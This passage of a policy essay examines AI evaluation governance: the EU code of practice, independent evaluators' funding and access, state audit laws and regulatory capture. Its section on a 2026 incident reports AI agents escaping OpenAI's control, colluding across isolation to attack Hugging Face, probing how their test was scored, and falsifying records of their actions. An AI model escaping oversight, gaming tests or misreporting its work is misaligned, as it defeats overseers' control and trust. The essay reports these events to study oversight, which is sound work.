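The AI Office can demand documents from a developer and test its models or appoint independent experts to test them. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. Britain's AISI has none of these powers. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

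A signatory's main defence is that it followed the code, so a weak clause in the code can weaken the law in practice. In a possible example found by a member of the European Parliament, the code seems to excuse developers in some circumstances from recording the energy their models use, which the Act requires. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that the Commission said it could only accept or reject the code as a whole. In early 2026 the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts.

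If the Commission is right, a single bad clause is very hard to remove. Rejecting the whole code over energy records would also remove the rules on outside evaluation. The drafters could amend the code, but companies would have to sign the new version, and those that like the clause could refuse.

### A permanent body for test standards

An earlier proposal would have relied less on one round of negotiation. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper written mostly at the research organisation RAND, called for a permanent group of independent researchers to maintain the EU's standards for evaluations. The group would publish new standards about once a year, or sooner if experts raised an alarm. It would also approve outside evaluators, review them regularly, and audit tests run by developers, outside evaluators and the AI Office.

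The standards would promote four qualities in tests. A test should measure accurately what happens in the test (internal validity) and predict what happens elsewhere (external validity). Other people should be able to get the same result (reproducibility) and run the test on their own equipment (portability). The final code requires the first three but leaves the developer to work out how to achieve them. A taskforce could, for instance, specify how many attempts a hacking test needs and update the number when models or costs change.

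Paskov and colleagues suggest that the taskforce join either the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, whose members must be independent of AI developers, or the Act's advisory forum, which can include people from the industry. Even if it joins the panel, they want developers to contribute information from outside. Developers would promise to share details such as how they drew out a model's abilities and how many hours their staff spent testing it, and to provide versions of the model without safeguards.

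Paskov and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the plan. The EU may not be able to match industry salaries for good testers, and rules on conflicts of interest would shrink the pool of candidates further. Detailed standards would make extra work for evaluators, who are already scarce, and might give the public a false sense of security. The taskforce could also become as slow as the standards committee if its members had to reach consensus.

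If the EU gave the taskforce's standards legal force, the taskforce would have an important advantage over the group that wrote the code, because companies wouldn't have to sign the standards for them to take effect. The taskforce would still need the companies' knowledge, but the AI Office can now demand much of that information by law, so the taskforce could consult developers without bargaining with them over the text.

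## Can private evaluators check the companies that pay them?

The EU's code lets a developer skip outside tests if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. That could easily happen, because few organisations do this work. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that there are only a few dozen in the world. These third-party evaluators belong to neither a developer nor a government, but most depend on the companies they examine. Some need fees, and even an evaluator that refuses money needs access to the model, which a company can deny if it disliked the last report.

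### Money, access and publication

METR, the non-profit that tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it accepts free use of their models. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to keep relations with the companies "cordial". It also shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because people with the necessary expertise have usually met.

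Other evaluators do take company money. Epoch AI's *Support us* says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, but it also has contracts with AI companies such as Google and with the British department that houses AISI. Developers also pay for some outside research through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *AI Safety Fund* supports work on standardised third-party evaluations, among other things. The fund's backers include the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences. A separate organisation, Meridian Prime, administers it, which should stop a company from choosing its own examiners. The most recent call for proposals closed in January 2025.

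Developers often control how evaluation results are published, as OpenAI does through its right to approve assessors' publications. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive people, advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published this advice, one of Apollo's most critical findings, in its own report on the model in May 2025. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but when a developer's report contains no such criticism, readers can't tell whether the evaluator had none or the developer left it out.

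The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has tried to make these conditions visible through a voluntary standard, AEF-1, under which evaluators answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. The group's chair, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, a non-profit that researches and evaluates AI systems. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, disclosed under the standard that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit and then got four days, although AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

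Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that evaluators commonly get ten to fourteen days' notice before a release. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo blamed the companies' bargaining power and called for laws that specify how extensive outside evaluations must be. AEF-1 lets readers see that a test was rushed, but it can't get the evaluator more time.

### Six days at OpenAI

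In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the reports that OpenAI and two outside research organisations published on 26 August. OpenAI had invited both organisations, and their terms show what a company will currently accept when it volunteers for an investigation.

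For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how their test was scored, more than to steal the answers. It also found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, though all the falsification it saw was small in scale.

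The investigation improved because METR pointed out gaps in the data OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It then invited METR back and gave it a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check how complete this collection was, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in the collection had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. If the work had ended after the planned two days, METR would have relied on a sample chosen by the company it was investigating.

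OpenAI set the period METR could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. METR could therefore explain in detail what the agents did but could not judge whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care, which a regulator would probably want to know first.

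The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation should let investigators run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, METR got the transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. It could not run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, a model OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

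OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It also limited quotations of the models' raw reasoning to thirty, while METR's private report contained more than 100. As a compromise, METR put a statement at the top of the report saying whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't mention, which allowed METR to warn readers about missing information without disclosing it. METR reported that OpenAI had not.

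METR took no fee for the work but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. Most of that went on running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was the only practical way to read so many long transcripts in six days. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and couldn't rule out that Sol had lied.

In an unusually frank footnote to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, METR acknowledges worrying that a damaging report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. It says this worry affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted evaluators to have the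 kind of access and editorial freedom that America's transport accident investigators have, and wanted the law to require this if companies wouldn't grant it. The criticism of the terms seems fair, but METR's account is far more detailed than anything a regulator could have demanded from OpenAI at the time, and it includes the facts about scope and redaction that its critics rely on.

### AVERI's assurance levels

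Outside reports would be easier to judge if evaluators had common names for a quick visit and a deep investigation. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is trying to supply these names. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched it in January 2026 because he thinks companies shouldn't evaluate themselves, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that aims to make third-party audits "effective and universal". It mainly works on how audits should be done.

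AVERI proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes as a scale from limited to very high assurance. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access and examines more of the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the lowest level is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that would work even if the developer were trying to deceive the auditor. METR's investigation would sit near the bottom, despite its access to the agents' reasoning, because it was short and the company had agreed to only seven questions. A law could require a particular level, and a company could then no longer pass off a four-day test as a full audit. The higher levels would cost more and expose more of a company's secrets, so developers will probably resist them.

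AVERI accepts free computing from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). The distinction makes some sense, because an institute can't pay salaries or rent with computing credits, so losing them wouldn't close it. But METR could not have done its work at OpenAI without such credits, so an evaluator that relies on them can survive a quarrel with a developer and still lose the ability to examine that developer.

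An institute that refuses frontier developers' money also has to depend on other donors. AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff for two years. Its donors include Fathom, the foundation Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that stands to gain if audits become normal. Coefficient Giving's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. None of these donors is a frontier developer, but some of AVERI's money comes from people with a stake in the outcome.

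### Regulators that compete for customers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose giving private checkers a much larger role. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete by finding cheaper and better methods, and could pay salaries that attract people who would not work for a ministry. The government would check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients did too much harm.

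Judging regulators by results works best for frequent harms. Suppose a careless regulator's clients have a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, while a careful one's have a 0.2 per cent chance. After ten years, the careless regulator has about an 82 per cent chance of a clean record (0.98¹⁰), compared with 98 per cent for the careful one. The government would usually see two clean records and couldn't tell the regulators apart. It would have to look at test results and near misses instead, so it would still need to know whether the tests are any good.

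How the government pays regulators also matters. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled this in *Both Eyes Open* (2023), with companies and regulators copying whichever strategies have been most successful. They found that paying a regulator a bounty each time it catches a company behaving unsafely can fail, because companies learn how thorough each regulator is and adjust their behaviour.

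Suppose thorough testing costs a regulator an extra $3 million a year, and it earns $10 million each time it catches a company taking risks. Companies behave well under a thorough regulator, so it catches nobody and loses $3 million. Companies take risks under a careless regulator, but it doesn't catch them and loses nothing. The careless regulator does better, and the others learn to copy it.

Bova and his colleagues recommend what they call "vigilant incentives". The government always pays the regulator, unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have found. In the example, the thorough regulator now earns $10 million and spends $3 million, leaving $7 million. The careless one keeps its $10 million only if nobody finds out. If the government discovers a miss with probability *d*, the careless regulator expects 10(1 − *d*) million, and thoroughness pays better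 when

7 > 10(1 − *d*), or *d* > 0.3.

More generally, *d* must exceed the extra cost of thorough testing divided by the payment. So the government has to find a good share of the failures that its private regulators missed, which means that even a regulatory market would need competent government testers, in something like AISI.

Dean Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers caused by misusing their models. That protection could appeal to companies that would fight a compulsory audit, and certifiers could update their standards faster than a legislature can amend a law.

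It would also give companies a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. If one certifier required eight weeks of tests and another required two, both certificates would give the same protection, but a company using the second could start selling six weeks earlier. Ball answers that the government could withdraw a lax certifier's authority, which would end the protection of every company it had certified. Companies would then have a reason to avoid certifiers with poor reputations. But the threat becomes less believable as a certifier grows. If most of the large developers used the same one, withdrawing its authority would expose them all to lawsuits at once, and officials might hesitate to do that over a few missed faults.

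### Three states and their auditors

US states have acted before Congress. Illinois became the first to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026).

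California passed two laws in September. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate skilled auditors as "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. The table compares the three laws.

| Law | Who approves auditors | Who pays | What independence means | What is published | Industry's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody; the developer chooses one with "demonstrated competence" | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | A summary and the auditor's report, with redactions | OpenAI supported it; a trade group opposed it |
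| California SB 813 | The Government Operations Agency | The audited company may pay market rates; the fee can't depend on the result | The auditor doesn't depend on the company's management and is free from its control | The agency's criteria for auditors | Trade associations opposed an earlier version |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency, through registration | Auditors pay fees for the register | No interest or relationship likely to impair objectivity; no job-seeking during the audit | Auditors' details; the audit report goes to the company | Trade associations opposed an earlier version |

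A third state, Virginia, has not decided what to require. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that HB 797 calls for a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors, and that a bill is expected in early 2027.

Illinois will make developers hire auditors a year before California's register has to open, and without any official list of competent auditors. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license auditors, but Congress hasn't passed it. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Illinois Senate, gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and may forbid note-taking. It must publish a summary and a copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but may remove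 trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the copy.

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has substantially complied with the law's rules, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. The developer writes that framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, so a company with weak thresholds could get an excellent report. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, which may show whether managers overruled the safety team, but doesn't have to test a model.

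The rule on fees also leaves a gap, because a developer that can't make this year's payment depend on the result can still hire a different auditor next year. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $1 million a year from a client it hopes to keep for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, it costs the auditor $2 million on average, even though the developer can legally switch. The state could close the gap by fixing auditors' terms for several years or by assigning auditors to companies, as an experiment with pollution auditors in India did. The fine for a developer's first violation is smaller, at most $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than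 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any of them.

The Illinois law's modest demands may help explain why a developer could support it. Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that OpenAI backed the law despite opposition from an industry trade group. OpenAI already used outside assessors, so an audit would cost it less than it would cost a rival that had never used them. OpenAI may also have backed the law because it thought audits were a good idea.

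### What California removed

SB 813 was at first very close to Ball's proposal. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records an early version in which the Attorney General would have authorised private bodies to certify AI models for renewable three-year terms. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This was weaker than the protection Ball wanted, but a certificate would still have been valuable to a company facing a lawsuit.

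Lawmakers dropped the presumption. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant in court but doesn't settle the case. Companies therefore have much less reason to look for a lenient auditor, but also less reason to hire one at all. The law doesn't require them to, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

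Companies will still have a say in who qualifies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a June version of the bill that would have created a seven-member commission, with two seats for businesses that develop or use AI. Instead of creating a commission, the final law requires the state agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and to report their findings to the legislature. Rivals may correct one another's claims about what is technically possible, but they also share an interest in easy audits. Fathom sponsored the bill and also donates to AVERI, which works on standards that the bill's auditors might use.

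An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The final version forbids them to seek or accept a job there only while the audit is under way, and adds a general ban on relationships that would impair their objectivity. In a field of a few dozen organisations, the 12-month ban might have deterred good people from becoming auditors. But an auditor who hopes to join the company after the audit has a reason to be lenient, and the general ban may be hard to apply when no job has been discussed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* lists TechCA, an industry association, among the bill's opponents in 2025. After Newsom signed both bills, Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* described them as approved by the industry and quoted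 OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The promises of September 2026

Developers also made voluntary promises that autumn. In mid-September Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. NPR describes this as the first such partnership in the field. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was interested in a similar arrangement. Embedded evaluators could avoid some of the problems that METR and SecureBio faced. They wouldn't have to finish in four days, and they could see how managers respond to a warning about a model.

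But Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. An evaluator who delayed a new Claude model could reduce the work available to colleagues at Accenture. According to NPR, neither company addressed this possible conflict in its press release. Illinois's independence rule might not exclude Accenture either, because the Senate's text doesn't define "financial interest".

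Three months earlier, in June, Anthropic had set a demanding standard in a proposal for compulsory outside evaluation, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. Under the proposal, the evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer, and individual reviewers should have no major conflicts. The evaluator should see the unredacted risk report and publish a review stating whether it disagrees with the developer's main claims. Except to protect confidential information, the developer generally shouldn't restrict what the evaluator publishes, even if it criticises how the developer behaved during the review. OpenAI's terms for METR fell short of this standard, and Illinois's law lets the developer make the redactions. Accenture's arrangement would come much closer if Anthropic let Accenture publish on those terms.

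On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. When NPR reported on the accord that week, Anthropic had named its embedded evaluator, while OpenAI's Altman had only expressed interest. Companies that already used outside evaluators could claim to have kept much of their promise on the day they signed, even if those evaluators got only four days with a model.

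## Have AI companies captured the rules meant to govern them?

When companies can keep a promise so easily, people may suspect them of having too much influence over the rules they will have to follow. AI companies take part in almost every stage of rule-making, so it is easy to accuse them of regulatory capture. The accusation is hard to prove because a company can change a rule without making it worse for the public.

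### What counts as capture

In his classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, for example by getting the state to keep new competitors out. Companies can win such favours because each has far more at stake than any one citizen. Suppose a weaker testing rule would save five developers $100 million a year each and cost each of 300 million people $3 a year in added risk. The developers would gain $500 million and the public would lose $900 million. But each developer could profitably spend millions on lobbyists, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon opposing the change to save $3.

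Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) distinguishes a narrow sense of capture, in which a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency that is supposed to control it, from a broad sense, in which special interests affect any kind of government action. Accusations of capture in AI mostly use the broad sense, since few countries have an agency for frontier AI that a company could manipulate.

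An industry can capture its regulator without bribes or threats. James Kwak, who studied financial regulation in the years leading up to the 2008 crisis, described "cultural capture", in which officials come to share an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, admire them or know them socially. Wendy Wagner described information capture in a 2010 article on American rule-making. US agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, so a company with enough staff can gain an advantage by sending more technical material than officials or other groups have time to read. A company can also gain an advantage by withholding information the regulator needs.

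Capture can make a rule too weak, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls "corrosive capture". It can also produce a strict rule that mainly hurts an established company's competitors, which was closer to Stigler's concern. A $10 million licence would take 0.05 per cent of annual revenue from a developer that earns $20 billion, and 20 per cent from one that earns $50 million. The large developer may welcome the licence even if it does nothing for safety.

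These two kinds of capture call for opposite remedies, so a critic who says only that AI rules are "captured" hasn't said whether they should be stricter. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, worries that companies such as Google and Facebook will shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that laws written for a particular technology will protect established firms. He would rely mostly on general law, such as the rules on fraud and compensation for harm. That would deny large companies a law they could use against rivals. But it would also suit a company that wanted no testing duties, unless the courts made the company pay heavily for the harm its models caused.

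Carpenter and David Moss set a standard of proof for claims of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture must state what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They must also show that the industry deliberately pursued this change and was effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

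Showing capture requires showing that companies caused a rule to change, because a regulator may agree with a company for good reasons. Suppose companies had asked for 12 of the changes a regulator made to a draft. If officials would have made nine of those anyway because the draft was faulty, the companies caused only three. Outsiders can see which changes the companies asked for, but they have to work out which ones the companies caused.

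Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong and weak capture. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, so abolishing the regulation may be the right response. Under weak capture, the regulation still does more good than harm, and the better response is to repair it.

### How capture could enter a testing rule

A company could influence a testing rule through the choice of risk, test, threshold or checker. The table gives examples of how each choice could weaken a rule on AI-assisted hacking or turn it against smaller developers.

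| Choice | How it could weaken the rule | How it could burden smaller rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Officials concentrate on dangers that large developers already manage | The rule covers only dangers from downloadable models, which large developers don't release |
| Test | Testers use a plain harness that hides some of the model's ability | The test needs equipment that only a large company can afford |
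| Threshold | Only a model far beyond current ones would cross it | It stays fixed while models improve, until small developers cross it too |
| Checker | The developer picks an evaluator that wants repeat business | Few evaluators qualify, and large developers have already booked them |

In his proposal for private certifiers, Ball writes that because the frontier moves so quickly, a threshold set for today's best models will later cover many others, including models from smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He would rather regulate the companies at the frontier than individual models. A legislature could also raise the threshold regularly, but large developers could then ask each time for too large an increase.

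Most of the choices in the table could also have an innocent explanation. An expensive test may be the only one that works, and a regulator may set a high threshold because it doubts the test's accuracy. The choices alone therefore can't prove capture, and researchers have looked for evidence of how companies try to influence such choices.

### Who decides what the debate is about?

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports on 17 interviews with AI policy specialists in January and February 2024. Most worked at universities, think tanks or campaign groups, and two were current or former congressional staff. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

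Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13, and influence through academics in 10. The high status of technology executives and engineers, which is one of Kwak's routes to cultural capture, came up in seven. But no interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance.

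Some of the agenda-setting concerned measurement. One researcher complained that companies treat demographic variety in generated text and images as the main goal of AI ethics, a focus that leaves out effects on jobs and economic inequality. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details because they know the statistics better and can produce more of them. A testing law gives them many such details, and a committee that spends its hearings on whether a hacking test should allow one attempt or ten may never discuss who should pay when a hospital loses its records.

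Technical advice can also improve a law. According to the same staffer, congressional offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. Companies have helped fund some of the positions that provide this expertise. The public gained from the advice if the extreme proposals were unworkable, but if they were sound, the companies got a weaker law for little money. The companies' funding doesn't establish which of these happened.

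The counts show in how many interviews a mechanism came up, not how often companies use it or how well it works. The sample was small and not random, and the table of mechanisms may have prompted some answers. The experts also spoke before California's fight over SB 1047 and before anyone had drafted the EU's code. Most did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, though many worried about the industry's influence. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would probably have disagreed about which goals a captured policy had moved away from.

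Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They listed 27 patterns, such as lobbying, political donations, ignoring existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do, and found 249 instances. They sampled 75 of the articles from Reuters coverage around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum.

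Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the researchers' collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. People moving between government and industry jobs appeared in 24 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second. The total of 249 therefore depends heavily on which articles the researchers read, and they don't present it as a measure of how much capture occurs or what causes it.

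The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two team members read each article separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 of the 100 articles and had no pattern in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any pattern on which they couldn't agree. This probably removed some mistakes, but another team might have chosen different labels.

Many of the patterns fall well short of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. A public complaint about unfair rules counts as "playing victim", even though some rules may be unfair. A company that violates copyright law has broken a rule without changing it, although the rule may become ineffective if nobody enforces it. Birhane and colleagues still urge policymakers to treat the spread of capture as an emergency, but a count of news reports can't support a conclusion that strong.

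The study gives better evidence about the arguments over AI regulation. The researchers found a narrative justifying industry influence in 49 of the articles. The most common, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. They also found officials repeating industry arguments, most often about competitiveness. This fits the interviewees' emphasis on agenda-setting. But a minister who says regulation slows innovation may have got the idea from a company, an economist or a struggling business in their constituency.

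### Who supplies the evidence?

Public comments allow a more direct check for information capture, because agencies publish most of what each group sends them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 comments from 40 dockets, the files in which American federal agencies collect responses to a proposed rule or a request for information. All 40 concerned AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In a test against comments they had labelled by hand, the model found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations, depending on the format.

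Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than any other group except individuals, which suggests that they were not overwhelming agencies with technical evidence. At equal length, comments from government bodies, civil society groups, trade associations and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. The researchers estimate that a business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with nearly ten for a university comment. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites.

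Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They point out that business comments contain little evidence, which conflicts with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy.

They also checked how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. More than half of the 779 commenters in this analysis did so at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8 per cent of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Any risk from commenters repeatedly promoting their own evidence therefore comes from several kinds of organisation.

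When businesses cited their own research, 64.1 per cent of the citations were to preprints, papers that no journal or conference had yet reviewed, compared with 48.6 per cent for civil society groups and 38.5 per cent for universities. This could mean that companies are giving regulators unreviewed claims about their own products, but the business figure is based on only 117 citations. Preprints are also normal in AI research. They made up 41.9 per cent of all the research cited, and that share did not differ reliably between groups.

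One sentence in the paper's discussion says that businesses cite their own research most often, but the paper's figures contradict this. Universities wrote 40.3 per cent of the research that businesses cited, while businesses wrote 15.6 per cent.

The study is only a partial test of Wagner's theory, which is about the volume of information. The researchers compared how densely each group cited sources in comments of equal length, which leaves out any advantage a company gains by writing more. They also excluded reports attached to the comments, where a company might put its bulkiest technical material. But only 165 submissions had several attachments, so including the reports would probably have changed little.

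The researchers couldn't tell whether the comments influenced any rule, because many of the dockets haven't led to one. Earlier studies of American rule-making had mixed results. According to Tran and colleagues, Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love, who examined 854 federal rules, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a company's comment at length mainly to protect itself in court.

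AI companies may also have little need to flood an agency with information, since they can withhold information it lacks. Such control over information came up in nine of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, while information overload came up in only one. One example was OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models. If a company never reveals how hard it tried to draw out a model's hacking ability, researchers have no citation to count. Comments also don't record what lobbyists say in meetings, and Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

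### When a company's test becomes a "standard"

Companies can also gain influence through the tests they publish. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that officials and companies often speak of AI evaluations as if they were standards. A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something. Experts write it, usually through a process that lets manufacturers, customers and regulators object. In other industries, an evaluation typically checks whether a product meets an existing standard. In AI, the evaluation often comes first and then serves as the standard, although nobody has agreed on one.

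A company that publishes tests for child safety or election misinformation can seem an authority on children or elections as well as software. Experts haven't agreed on which tests are good, so the company can also choose among many competing ones. If officials accept its choice as a standard, the company has made a policy decision that looks like a technical one.

Abdu and Jacobs also argue that companies use the comparison with standards to delay regulation, but one of their examples is weak. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with that for aeroplanes and cars, and asked for funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for postponing regulation, but Amodei said the research was needed to make "a testing and auditing regime" effective, which suggests that he expected such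 a regime. The failures of well-known benchmarks in 2026 also support his view that the science is immature.

Formal standards bodies don't remove the problem either. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that powerful companies may push for complex standards that smaller competitors struggle to meet, or fund the research a standard relies on. The EU's committee on AI standards had formal procedures but still depended heavily on delegates from technology companies and consultancies.

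Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to decide a test's purpose before anyone builds it, with help from the people affected and from experts in the harm. For a rule on AI-assisted hacking, hospital security staff could help decide what counts as a dangerous attack before a developer or university designed the simulated networks for the test. The developer would still influence how the test works but would have less control over what it measures.

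Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge make a related argument in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). As Tran and colleagues summarise it, technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For instance, a developer might tell a legislature that its models already go through thorough safety tests, so the law only needs to encourage companies to keep testing. Even excellent tests could help the company avoid a legal duty in this way.

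Safety research can also strengthen the case for regulation, as developers' warnings did in the debate over SB 1047. A company that publishes an alarming result gives its critics evidence they could not have produced. Yew and Judge's argument is therefore most persuasive when a company cites its safety work as a reason to oppose a legal duty and outsiders can't check that work.

Tran and colleagues point out that AI may be especially prone to capture because regulators rely heavily on technical expertise that the companies are often best placed to produce. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared AI with the nuclear energy industry of the 1950s, because so few credible leaders on AI policy are independent of the industry and likely to stay that way. But AI attracts much more public attention than most technical subjects, so a legislature can't easily grant the industry a favour unnoticed,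 although a working group that decides how many attempts a test allows gets far less scrutiny.

### Why would a company ask for regulation?

Some AI companies supported binding rules in 2026. Anthropic proposed compulsory outside evaluation in June, and OpenAI backed the Illinois law that will require yearly audits. Sceptics and supporters of the companies interpret these positions very differently.

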